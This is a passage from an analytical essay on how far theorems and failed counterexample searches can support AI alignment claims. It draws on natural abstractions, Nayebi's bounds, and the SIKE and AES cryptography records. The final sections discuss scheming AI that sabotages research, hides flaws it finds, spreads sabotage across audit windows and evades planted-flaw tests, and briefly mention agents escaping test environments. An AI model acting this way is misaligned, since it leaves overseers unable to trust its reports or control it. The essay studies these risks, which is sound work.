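Earlier experiments had found that training hard against small reward models makes answers worse. If the reward models' errors are light-tailed, the theorem explains this only when the errors depend on true value, as Kwa and colleagues suspect they do. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works. They also doubt that ordinary training would usually find the low-penalty policies in their theorem, since the theorem proves only that such policies exist.

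Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce a new error. If a trading program's reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed amount, the program receives the same reward for losing that amount as for losing a thousand times as much.

### Exact statements, approximate use: natural abstractions

Richens and Kwa both give formulas for calculating the effect of a false assumption. This calculation is much harder for a theorem about an infinite limit, as John Wentworth found in his work on *natural abstractions*. Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world leads very different minds to many of the same high-level concepts. If he is right, researchers could hope to find human concepts such as "tree" or "window" inside an AI.

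Nate Soares, who shares this hope, illustrates it with a box of gas. Someone who knew every particle's exact starting position and speed, and had enough computing power, could predict the speed of particle 57 a long time later. Anyone with much less information or computing power, even a superintelligence, can do little better than use the gas's total energy to work out how likely each speed is. Any good predictor of the gas will therefore need the concept of energy. Soares would like to know whether good predictors similarly need the concept of a window.

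Wentworth's Telephone Theorem (2021) is about which information survives when it travels a long way. In a line of people whispering a message to each other, M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth person hears. Each person hears only the previous one, so the information that Mₙ contains about M₀ never increases and must approach a limit. According to the theorem, only features that people pass on perfectly survive in this limit. More formally, there are functions fₙ such that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with a probability that approaches 1, and fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the surviving information about M₀. For a sealed box of gas, energy is such a feature.

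Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each person passes it on incorrectly 1% of the time. The message is right 91% of the time after ten people, 57% after 100 and almost exactly half the time after 1,000, and in the limit it is lost. It would also be lost in the limit if each person erred only once in a million times, although it would still be right 99.9% of the time after 1,000 people. Most everyday concepts presumably depend on information that lasts a long time but not forever, and the theorem treats this information like noise.

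In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a critique of Wentworth's programme. They pointed out that his theorems concern infinite limits, but people form abstractions in finite situations. The theorems also didn't cover how a mind represents an abstraction, and almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major experiments.

The critics also objected that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. A definition of "natural" that changes with that choice wouldn't show that an AI will share our concepts. Wentworth thought locality, which Kosoy also assumes, settles this, because it makes no sense to define a variable that mixes five distant places. One critic answered that physicists often describe particles by their common centre of mass and each one's distance from it, and these variables mix the positions of all the particles.

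Soares reached a similar view of the theorems by trying to build small examples. Whenever he found a counterexample, the theorem turned out to need infinitely many variables, and the amount of shared information in the infinite case wasn't the limit of the amounts in ever larger finite cases. The world contains only finitely many windows, so he couldn't see what the theorem implied about them. The theorem worked only at infinity, which is the reverse of the equations physicists often use, which work well in finite cases and break down at infinity.

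He also thought Wentworth had oversold the mathematics, because he couldn't trace the claims in English back to the proofs. Pfleiderer makes a similar complaint about economists. Another researcher, who had talked to Wentworth regularly, said he had never felt misled, because Wentworth had told him that the field was young and the mathematics only suggestive.

Wentworth largely agreed about the finite case. He had left his proofs as sketches because he didn't want to formalise them before he knew how to handle approximations, which he admitted had proved harder than he expected. He also conceded that he had been overexcited when he treated perfectly conserved features as if they would always form a short summary. He defended the lack of large experiments by arguing that it is hard to know what an experiment measures until the theory is clearer, though he had run some simple checks on networks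 that recognise handwritten digits.

In later work on *natural latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell proved results that allow for error. Suppose two photographs show the same street. One observer summarises the street with a variable Λ. Once you know Λ, one photograph tells you at most ε bits about the other. A second observer uses a variable Λ′, which you can work out from either photograph alone with at most η bits of uncertainty. A short argument then shows that

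H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + 2η,

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once you know Λ. If ε is 0.01 and η is 0.02, at most 0.05 bits remain. If Λ′ is the answer to a yes-or-no question, somebody who knows Λ can then get it right at least 97.5% of the time.

This is a large improvement, because it applies to two photographs instead of an infinite series, and small errors in the assumptions cause only small errors in the conclusion. A researcher could also run an experiment to estimate ε and η for concepts inside a trained network. But the result is still about variables that somebody has already chosen, and it applies only if both observers have concepts that meet its conditions.

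### Impossibility results: a false assumption as a way out

A theorem's safety guarantee may not hold if one of its assumptions is false, but a false assumption in a proof that safety is impossible may offer a way to achieve safety.

Some people argue that nobody can ever verify that an AI is safe, because the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always answer it correctly. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever do harm. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the result is "safe", and stops if the result is "harmful". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

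The critical assumption is that the checker has to handle every program. As Omohundro replied, engineers can design programs that they know how to verify. A program that counts to 100 and stops will certainly stop, even though no method can decide this for every program. A checker can also avoid the contradiction by rejecting everything it can't verify, though this means rejecting some safe systems. Or it can check each action instead of the AI's code, as the water tank's verifier did.

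These replies don't help much with a trained network that nobody designed to be verifiable. If its inputs and running time are limited, the problem is decidable, because somebody could in principle try every input. But with 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, that would take far too much computation in practice, and the theorem doesn't measure how much computation checking requires.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, does try to measure a cost. He models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some artificial, about M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their expected scores for each task differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. They are cooperative and perfectly rational, and in the basic version they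 have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M · N² · log(1/ε).

For one person and one AI, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, his proof requires about 5.6 bits per task. A million tasks would take 5.6 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The bound becomes a serious barrier only if the number of tasks is astronomically large, such as the roughly 10³⁰ there would be if every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts needed its own objective.

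Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for ideal agents, it will be at least as hard for real ones. This is reasonable for the agents, but he also chose unrelated objectives for his proof, so agreeing about one task doesn't help with the next. People's values probably aren't like that. Someone who objects to stealing a car will usually object to stealing a bicycle. If values have enough of this structure, the agents can agree on many tasks at once, and the bound doesn't apply.

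The N² in the formula also seems to depend on the assumption that one message can never help two pairs of agents. The proof adds up the bits that every pair needs. In its example, the agents hold numbers and have to agree on a multiple of their sum. They could all send their numbers to one agent, who would add them up and send back the total, and the number of messages would then grow in proportion to N. Nayebi considers the number of objectives a more fundamental bottleneck than the number of agents.

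The paper's most dramatic figure, a number of steps with about 26 billion digits, is an upper bound on how long one particular method could take. Nayebi calculates it for agents with limited computing power, and it is that large even for a single task with one possible state and very loose standards of agreement. But if there is only one state, both agents can look up its score and have nothing to discuss, so the figure shows how loose the bound is rather than how hard alignment is. He has since proved lower bounds that grow in proportion to D for agents with unlimited computing power and exponentially with D for agents with limited power. These bounds require further assumptions about how the agents communicate and sample the world. They are better evidence of difficulty, particularly where agents have to agree about events that almost never turn up in a sample.

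One commenter on this work suggested that training data might offer a way around the bound. Developers train language models on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁵ bits. If human values are complicated but a model can infer most of them from this data, people may only have to point the model to what it has already learned. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed but said that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both are right, because the theorem is about the number of bits and doesn't cover how hard they are to get.

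Nayebi treats the bounds as a guide to what developers should attempt, such as aligning an AI to a few objectives suited to its job, concentrating on the states where mistakes are dangerous, or looking for structure that makes D smaller. Another commenter suggested using natural latents to reduce D, and Nayebi thought they fitted well.

In a second paper, he proposes five objectives for a corrigible AI, in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve its off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The AI may never sacrifice an earlier objective for a later one, however large the gain. He proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in an extended version of the off-switch game, even when it sees only part of the world.

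A critic pointed out that under strict priorities, an uncertain agent may never consider its other objectives, because almost any action will slightly change its expected success at the first. Nayebi answered that his safety objectives are tests of the next step, not forecasts. For example, the agent can always satisfy the first one by waiting for a person's approval. The critic accepted this but said the difficulty was now building an AI that really is that short-sighted about its safety objectives.

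Nayebi also proves that undecidability returns when the task is to verify that an arbitrary agent, perhaps one that attackers have modified, will stay corrigible forever. He avoids this by limiting the period to be verified. An auditor can efficiently test behaviour over a few thousand tokens and then repeat the test. But an AI might pass every test by spreading sabotage over many such periods.

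## What a failed search for counterexamples shows

A theorist who spends a month trying to break a proposal and fails has some evidence that the proposal is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the theorist was to find a flaw if there was one. The same applies to an auditor who tests an AI for months and finds no sabotage.

Suppose researchers start out 90% sure that a new proposal has a serious flaw, which is reasonable if most earlier proposals had one. Let q be this starting probability, and let p be the probability that a single search finds a flaw that exists. After n independent searches that find nothing, the probability of a flaw is

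q(1 − p)ⁿ / ( q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q ).

Suppose a theoretical result has a 90% chance of containing a flaw, and each search for a counterexample has a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Five independent searches would all miss an existing flaw with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If all five find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.151/0.251, or about 60%. But if the five searches all look in the same places, the last four only repeat the first, and the probability falls only to 0.63/0.73, or about 86%.

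| Five searches that find nothing | Probability of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.3 | 60% |
| All in the same places, p = 0.3 | 86% |
| Independent, p = 0.6 | 8% |
| Independent, p = 0.05 | 87% |
| Independent, p = 0.3, but half of the possible flaws are of a kind no searcher can imagine | 84% |

Skill makes a large difference. Bringing the probability below 10% takes 13 independent failures when p is 0.3, but only five when p is 0.6. In the last row, more searching hardly helps, because the probability can never fall below 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

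Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for alignment proposals. The searchers may also be less independent than they seem. For example, every entrant in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge started from ARC's account of the problem.

### What a counterexample reveals

A successful search is easier to interpret, because one counterexample refutes a general claim and can also show why it was false. The philosopher Imre Lakatos explored this in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), in which an imaginary class discusses Leonhard Euler's conjecture that, for every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

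The teacher offers a proof that starts by imagining the solid is hollow, with a rubber surface. The teacher cuts out one face, stretches the rest flat on a table, and draws diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time while keeping track of the total.

The students then produce counterexamples. A picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. It breaks the first step of the proof, since the frame can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out. A small cube sitting on a larger one gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It breaks the second step, because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and the first line drawn across a ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two.

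Each solid refutes a step the teacher stated, so mathematicians can repair the theorem by turning those steps into conditions. Euler's formula then holds for solids whose surface can be laid flat once a face is removed and whose faces have no holes. The philosopher Gregory Currie describes a harder case, in which a counterexample refutes the conclusion but none of the stated premises. The proof must then rely on a hidden premise, which mathematicians have to find and add to the theorem as a condition. For example, the off-switch theorem relies on the unstated assumption that asking has no downside.

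Lakatos also lists responses that mainly protect the claim. One is *monster-barring*, which means redefining "polyhedron" so that the picture frame doesn't count as one. Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* calls it the most common defence. Another is to retreat to a safer claim, for example that the formula holds for all convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the formula fails for the picture frame, and it leaves out non-convex solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

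Alignment researchers face the same choice. Suppose a researcher claims that a training method makes an AI honest, and a critic describes a network that learns to tell its trainers whatever they already believe. The researcher could restrict the claim to networks that don't learn this. The restricted claim is true, but nobody can tell whether it applies to a given network without knowing whether that network is honest. A condition is worth adding if people can check it before they know whether the conclusion holds.

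The theorem about debate excludes obfuscated arguments by assuming a condition called stability. This condition has the advantage that researchers could try to measure it, but it also excludes long honest arguments.

### Working on both sides

Someone who can't find a counterexample may be trying to refute a true claim. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for proofs that certain tasks are impossible for networks of computers, advises alternating between trying to prove a claim and trying to refute it. She and her colleagues would try to prove that a task was impossible until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm that did it until they got stuck again. Working only on an impossibility proof is risky because the task may be possible. The step where a proof gets stuck also suggests what a counterexample would look like, and when attempted counterexamples keep failing for the same reason,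 that reason suggests a lemma.

Impossibility results can help engineers, although Brooker remarks in *The Essential Nancy Lynch* (2014) that they don't seem very useful at first, since they don't let computers do anything new. Lynch's best-known result, proved with Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson, is about several computers that have to agree on a value, with no limit on how long a message or a calculation may take. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) explains that a computer in this setting can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. If even one might crash, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement. With a known time limit, a computer that hasn't replied by the deadline must have crashed, and the proof no longer applies. Engineers therefore learned to stop looking for an algorithm that works without an extra condition such as a time limit.

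One participant in an online discussion worried that alignment researchers start from the assumption that their problems are solvable, and wanted at least a few people to try to prove the opposite. Small impossibility proofs can be useful even to optimists. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay that grew out of conversations with Christiano, has an example with two cameras pointed at a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked that camera:

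x = d or h₁,  y = d or h₂.

Here "d" seems to be the right way to translate "the diamond is there". But suppose the hacks always happen together, so that both formulas become "d or h". Swapping d and h then leaves the formulas unchanged, so no rule that looks only at the formulas can tell which letter stands for the diamond, and the task is impossible in this model. The essay then returns to the real problem and asks what structure the model leaves out. A real diamond and a real hacker presumably differ in more ways than their effect on two cameras, and a working method would have to use one of those differences.

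### SIKE: eleven years and one hour

Cryptographers regularly publish schemes for others to attack, so their record is useful for judging how strongly failed attacks support a scheme's security. SIKE was an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, based on a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. On 5 July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for such schemes.

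Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru broke SIKE in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (SIDH is the method behind SIKE). On a single core of an ordinary processor, they recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour and for the largest in less than 21 hours.

In SIKE, two people start from the same public curve. Each uses a secret to move to another curve and publishes the result. To let them reach a shared key, each also publishes what the secret does to certain points on the first curve. Castryck and Decru attacked the scheme using this extra information and a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The theorem was 14 years older than the key-exchange method, so the scheme had been open to this attack from the start.

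Dustin Moody, one of the leaders of the NIST competition, said the attack "came out of the blue" (Quanta Magazine, *'Post-Quantum' Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*). Eleven years of failed attempts to break the scheme had been weak evidence that it was secure, because few of the people who tried could have succeeded. In an article reposted by StatNano (2022), the cryptographer Jonathan Katz suspects that fewer than 50 people in the world understand both the mathematics and the cryptography involved. If a thousand cryptographers examine a scheme and only two know the theorem that breaks it, n in the formula is closer to two than to a thousand.

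Just before posting their paper, they learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas. Two teams came close to the same attack within weeks of each other, after more than a decade in which nobody had come close. This suggests that the earlier searchers shared a blind spot, as in the second row of the table.

Earlier attacks on SIDH, which Castryck and Decru listed in a 2023 talk, had been warnings. One of them worked when one person's secret was much larger than the other's. It also exploited the published points, but it didn't work on SIKE because the two secrets there were about the same size.

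In the discussion of Doge Protocol's (2022) forum post, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, Jao called the result legitimate and very impressive. He said the attack seemed to need special knowledge about the public starting curve, so a possible repair was to generate a random curve about which nobody had that knowledge. He did not claim that the repair would work, and he warned that attacks always get better. Eleven days later, another member reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version. Robert's *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time* proves that a fast attack exists even with a random starting curve.

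*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's warning that people may misidentify the "guilty lemma", the step of a proof that a counterexample refutes. Roughly that happened with SIDH. The weakness was in the points it published, though the starting curve looked responsible at first. Related schemes that don't publish such points, including CSIDH and SQISign, are unaffected. Cryptographers learned more about which designs to trust from a month of successful attacks than from eleven years of failed ones.

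### Why AES is better evidence

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects web traffic, bank cards and mobile phone networks. NIST chose its design in 2000 after an open competition. In *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Mouha (2021) examined the two decades of public attacks that followed and concluded that AES had not turned out significantly weaker than expected.

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers practise attacks on versions with fewer rounds. Their best attack reached seven rounds in 2000 and still only seven in 2021, when it needed about 2⁹⁷ pairs of original and encrypted blocks. Attacks on all ten rounds also exist, but they work through nearly every possible key by a slightly quicker method. The fastest that Mouha lists takes a little under a quarter of the time needed to try every key, or about 8 × 10³⁷ encryptions.

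These attacks on weaker versions make the failure to break the full cipher informative. They show that the searchers are skilled enough to find flaws where flaws exist, so p can't be tiny. They also show how far the searchers are from succeeding. If the best attack had advanced from seven rounds to eight and then nine, nobody would be much reassured that ten rounds had survived. There were also more searchers, and they had more to gain, because virtually every modern 64-bit processor has built-in instructions for AES.

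Age explains less of the difference. SIKE's method had survived for eleven years, and AES was about as secure after eleven years as after twenty. The maturity of the underlying mathematics probably matters more. In an email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*, Katz noted that SIKE was the second scheme in six months to reach the competition's third round and then be completely broken on an ordinary computer. He added that three of the four schemes NIST had chosen to standardise relied on fairly new assumptions whose difficulty nobody understood well. We should therefore assign a higher starting probability of a flaw to a new scheme than to an old one, even if both have survived the same number of attacks.

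The number of unbroken rounds measures only how far a cipher is from being broken by known kinds of attack. SIKE had a similar measure, based on how lopsided the secrets had to be for an attack to work, but the new attack made that measure irrelevant. Mouha cautions that no single number can measure a cipher's security, and notes that researchers were still finding new properties of AES after about 20 years.

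The AES record also covers only the algorithm, not the machines that run it. On processors that keep recently used data in a fast cache, looking up values in a table takes varying amounts of time, so an attacker who can measure how long the computation takes can recover the key from a vulnerable program within minutes. During the competition, reviewers thought table lookups were safe from such timing attacks. Failed attempts to break the algorithm on paper would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm's description doesn't include timing.

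### Signs that a search is making progress

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of a seven-round AES, so they have to judge a search by how its results change.

| What researchers notice | Why it may be progress | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining failures are more exotic | Repairs have removed the ordinary ones | The searchers don't know enough to see the ordinary ones |
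| One counterexample defeats many proposals | The proposals share a cause of failure | All the proposals came from people with the same ideas |
| Each repair adds fewer assumptions | The method itself is doing more of the work | The assumptions have moved into the definitions |

The first sign is the weakest. An exotic failure is reassuring if it depends on an unlikely coincidence, but an AI that searches billions of plans may still find it. The attack on SIKE was also exotic because it relied on a theorem from a distant part of geometry.

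The second is stronger if researchers can say what the failures have in common. *How to do theoretical research* quotes Terence Tao's description of how mathematicians do this. They notice that a method relies on some property, find a family of cases that lack it, and try to make the method work without it. They give up on the method only after tracing several failures to that property. They then know what the next method has to do differently, which they wouldn't have learned from a string of unrelated failures.

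The third sign depends on what each repair does. A repair is a bad sign if it blocks only the latest counterexample, particularly if the next one is found as quickly as it was for SIKE, or if it adds a condition that nobody can check without knowing the answer.

A claim may also survive only because it is too vague to test. The same essay gives the example of a method for sorting lists. Nobody can refute the claim that the method is "fast enough", but anyone can test the claim that it sorts n items with fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons by trying it on four numbers, where it must use fewer than 16. The essay also advises researchers to distrust the feeling that a proposal is "intuitively broken" and to keep working until they can state exactly why it fails, because a vague objection can't rule out a class of proposals.

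Researchers can also roughly estimate how much their search is missing. A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next discovery will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of discoveries. If researchers have collected 40 counterexamples and two are each the only one of its kind, the next one has about a 5% chance of being a new kind. If 20 are, the chance is about 50%, and the search is far from complete. But the rule only covers what the same searchers would find next if they kept looking in the same way, so it can't estimate how many counterexamples they would never think of.

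### When the searchers are AI systems

With AI systems, these searches could take far less effort. The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 had found flaws that people had missed. The AI system that verified parts of Signal's protocol also caught the known flaws in older versions. That test is similar to attacking AES with fewer rounds, because it measures how well the searcher finds flaws when they exist.

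In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of judging a piece of work, though most real judgements mix them. *Output-focused* evaluation examines the work itself, and *process-focused* evaluation examines how it came about. For example, a reader could judge a string theory textbook by checking its equations or by finding out who wrote it.

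If an AI produces a counterexample, people can often check it without trusting the AI. The attack on SIKE would have been just as convincing if a hostile program had written it, because anybody could run it and recover a key. But if an AI reports that it looked for a counterexample and found none, there is almost nothing to check, so people have to judge whether the AI was skilled enough, whether it tried, and whether it would have told them if it had found one.

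Carlsmith thinks process evidence is harder to get for AI than for people. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but an AI may have learned to produce whatever earns a good evaluation, and its evaluators may not know how to interpret its output. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or with formal methods, and less so about conceptual research, which people test mainly by thinking about it. He notes that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. People can check a counterexample to a precise theorem with formal methods, but judging whether a failure story is plausible is closer to conceptual research. Shah, for example, couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgements.

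Researchers can test the search process by planting flaws. If they hide 20 flaws in 20 proofs and an AI finds 18, its detection rate p is about 0.9. For a new proposal with a 90% chance of being flawed, one failed search by that AI would lower the chance to 47%. A second failed search, by an AI whose mistakes were independent of the first one's, would lower it to 8%. A thousand copies of the same model wouldn't amount to a thousand independent searches, because they share the same training and probably miss the same flaws. And because people have to invent the planted flaws, the measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of flaws people can imagine.

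Carlsmith suggests first using AI in experiments to test and improve these evaluation methods, before relying on it for conceptual work. This seems sensible, since planting flaws and counting how many an AI finds is an ordinary experiment whose result people can verify.

The hardest case is an AI that is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly works against its overseers in order to gain power. Carlsmith treats this case separately because such an AI might sabotage its research or deliberately hold back its best work. Suppose an AI checks a proposal for controlling it, and the proposal has a 90% chance of being flawed. The AI finds every flaw, but there is a 10% chance that it would conceal what it finds. If it reports nothing, the probability of a flaw is 0.09/0.19, or 47%. Asking it again doesn't help, because an AI that conceals a flaw once will presumably do so every time. Planting flaws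 may not expose it either, since it could report the ones it recognises as tests and conceal a real one.
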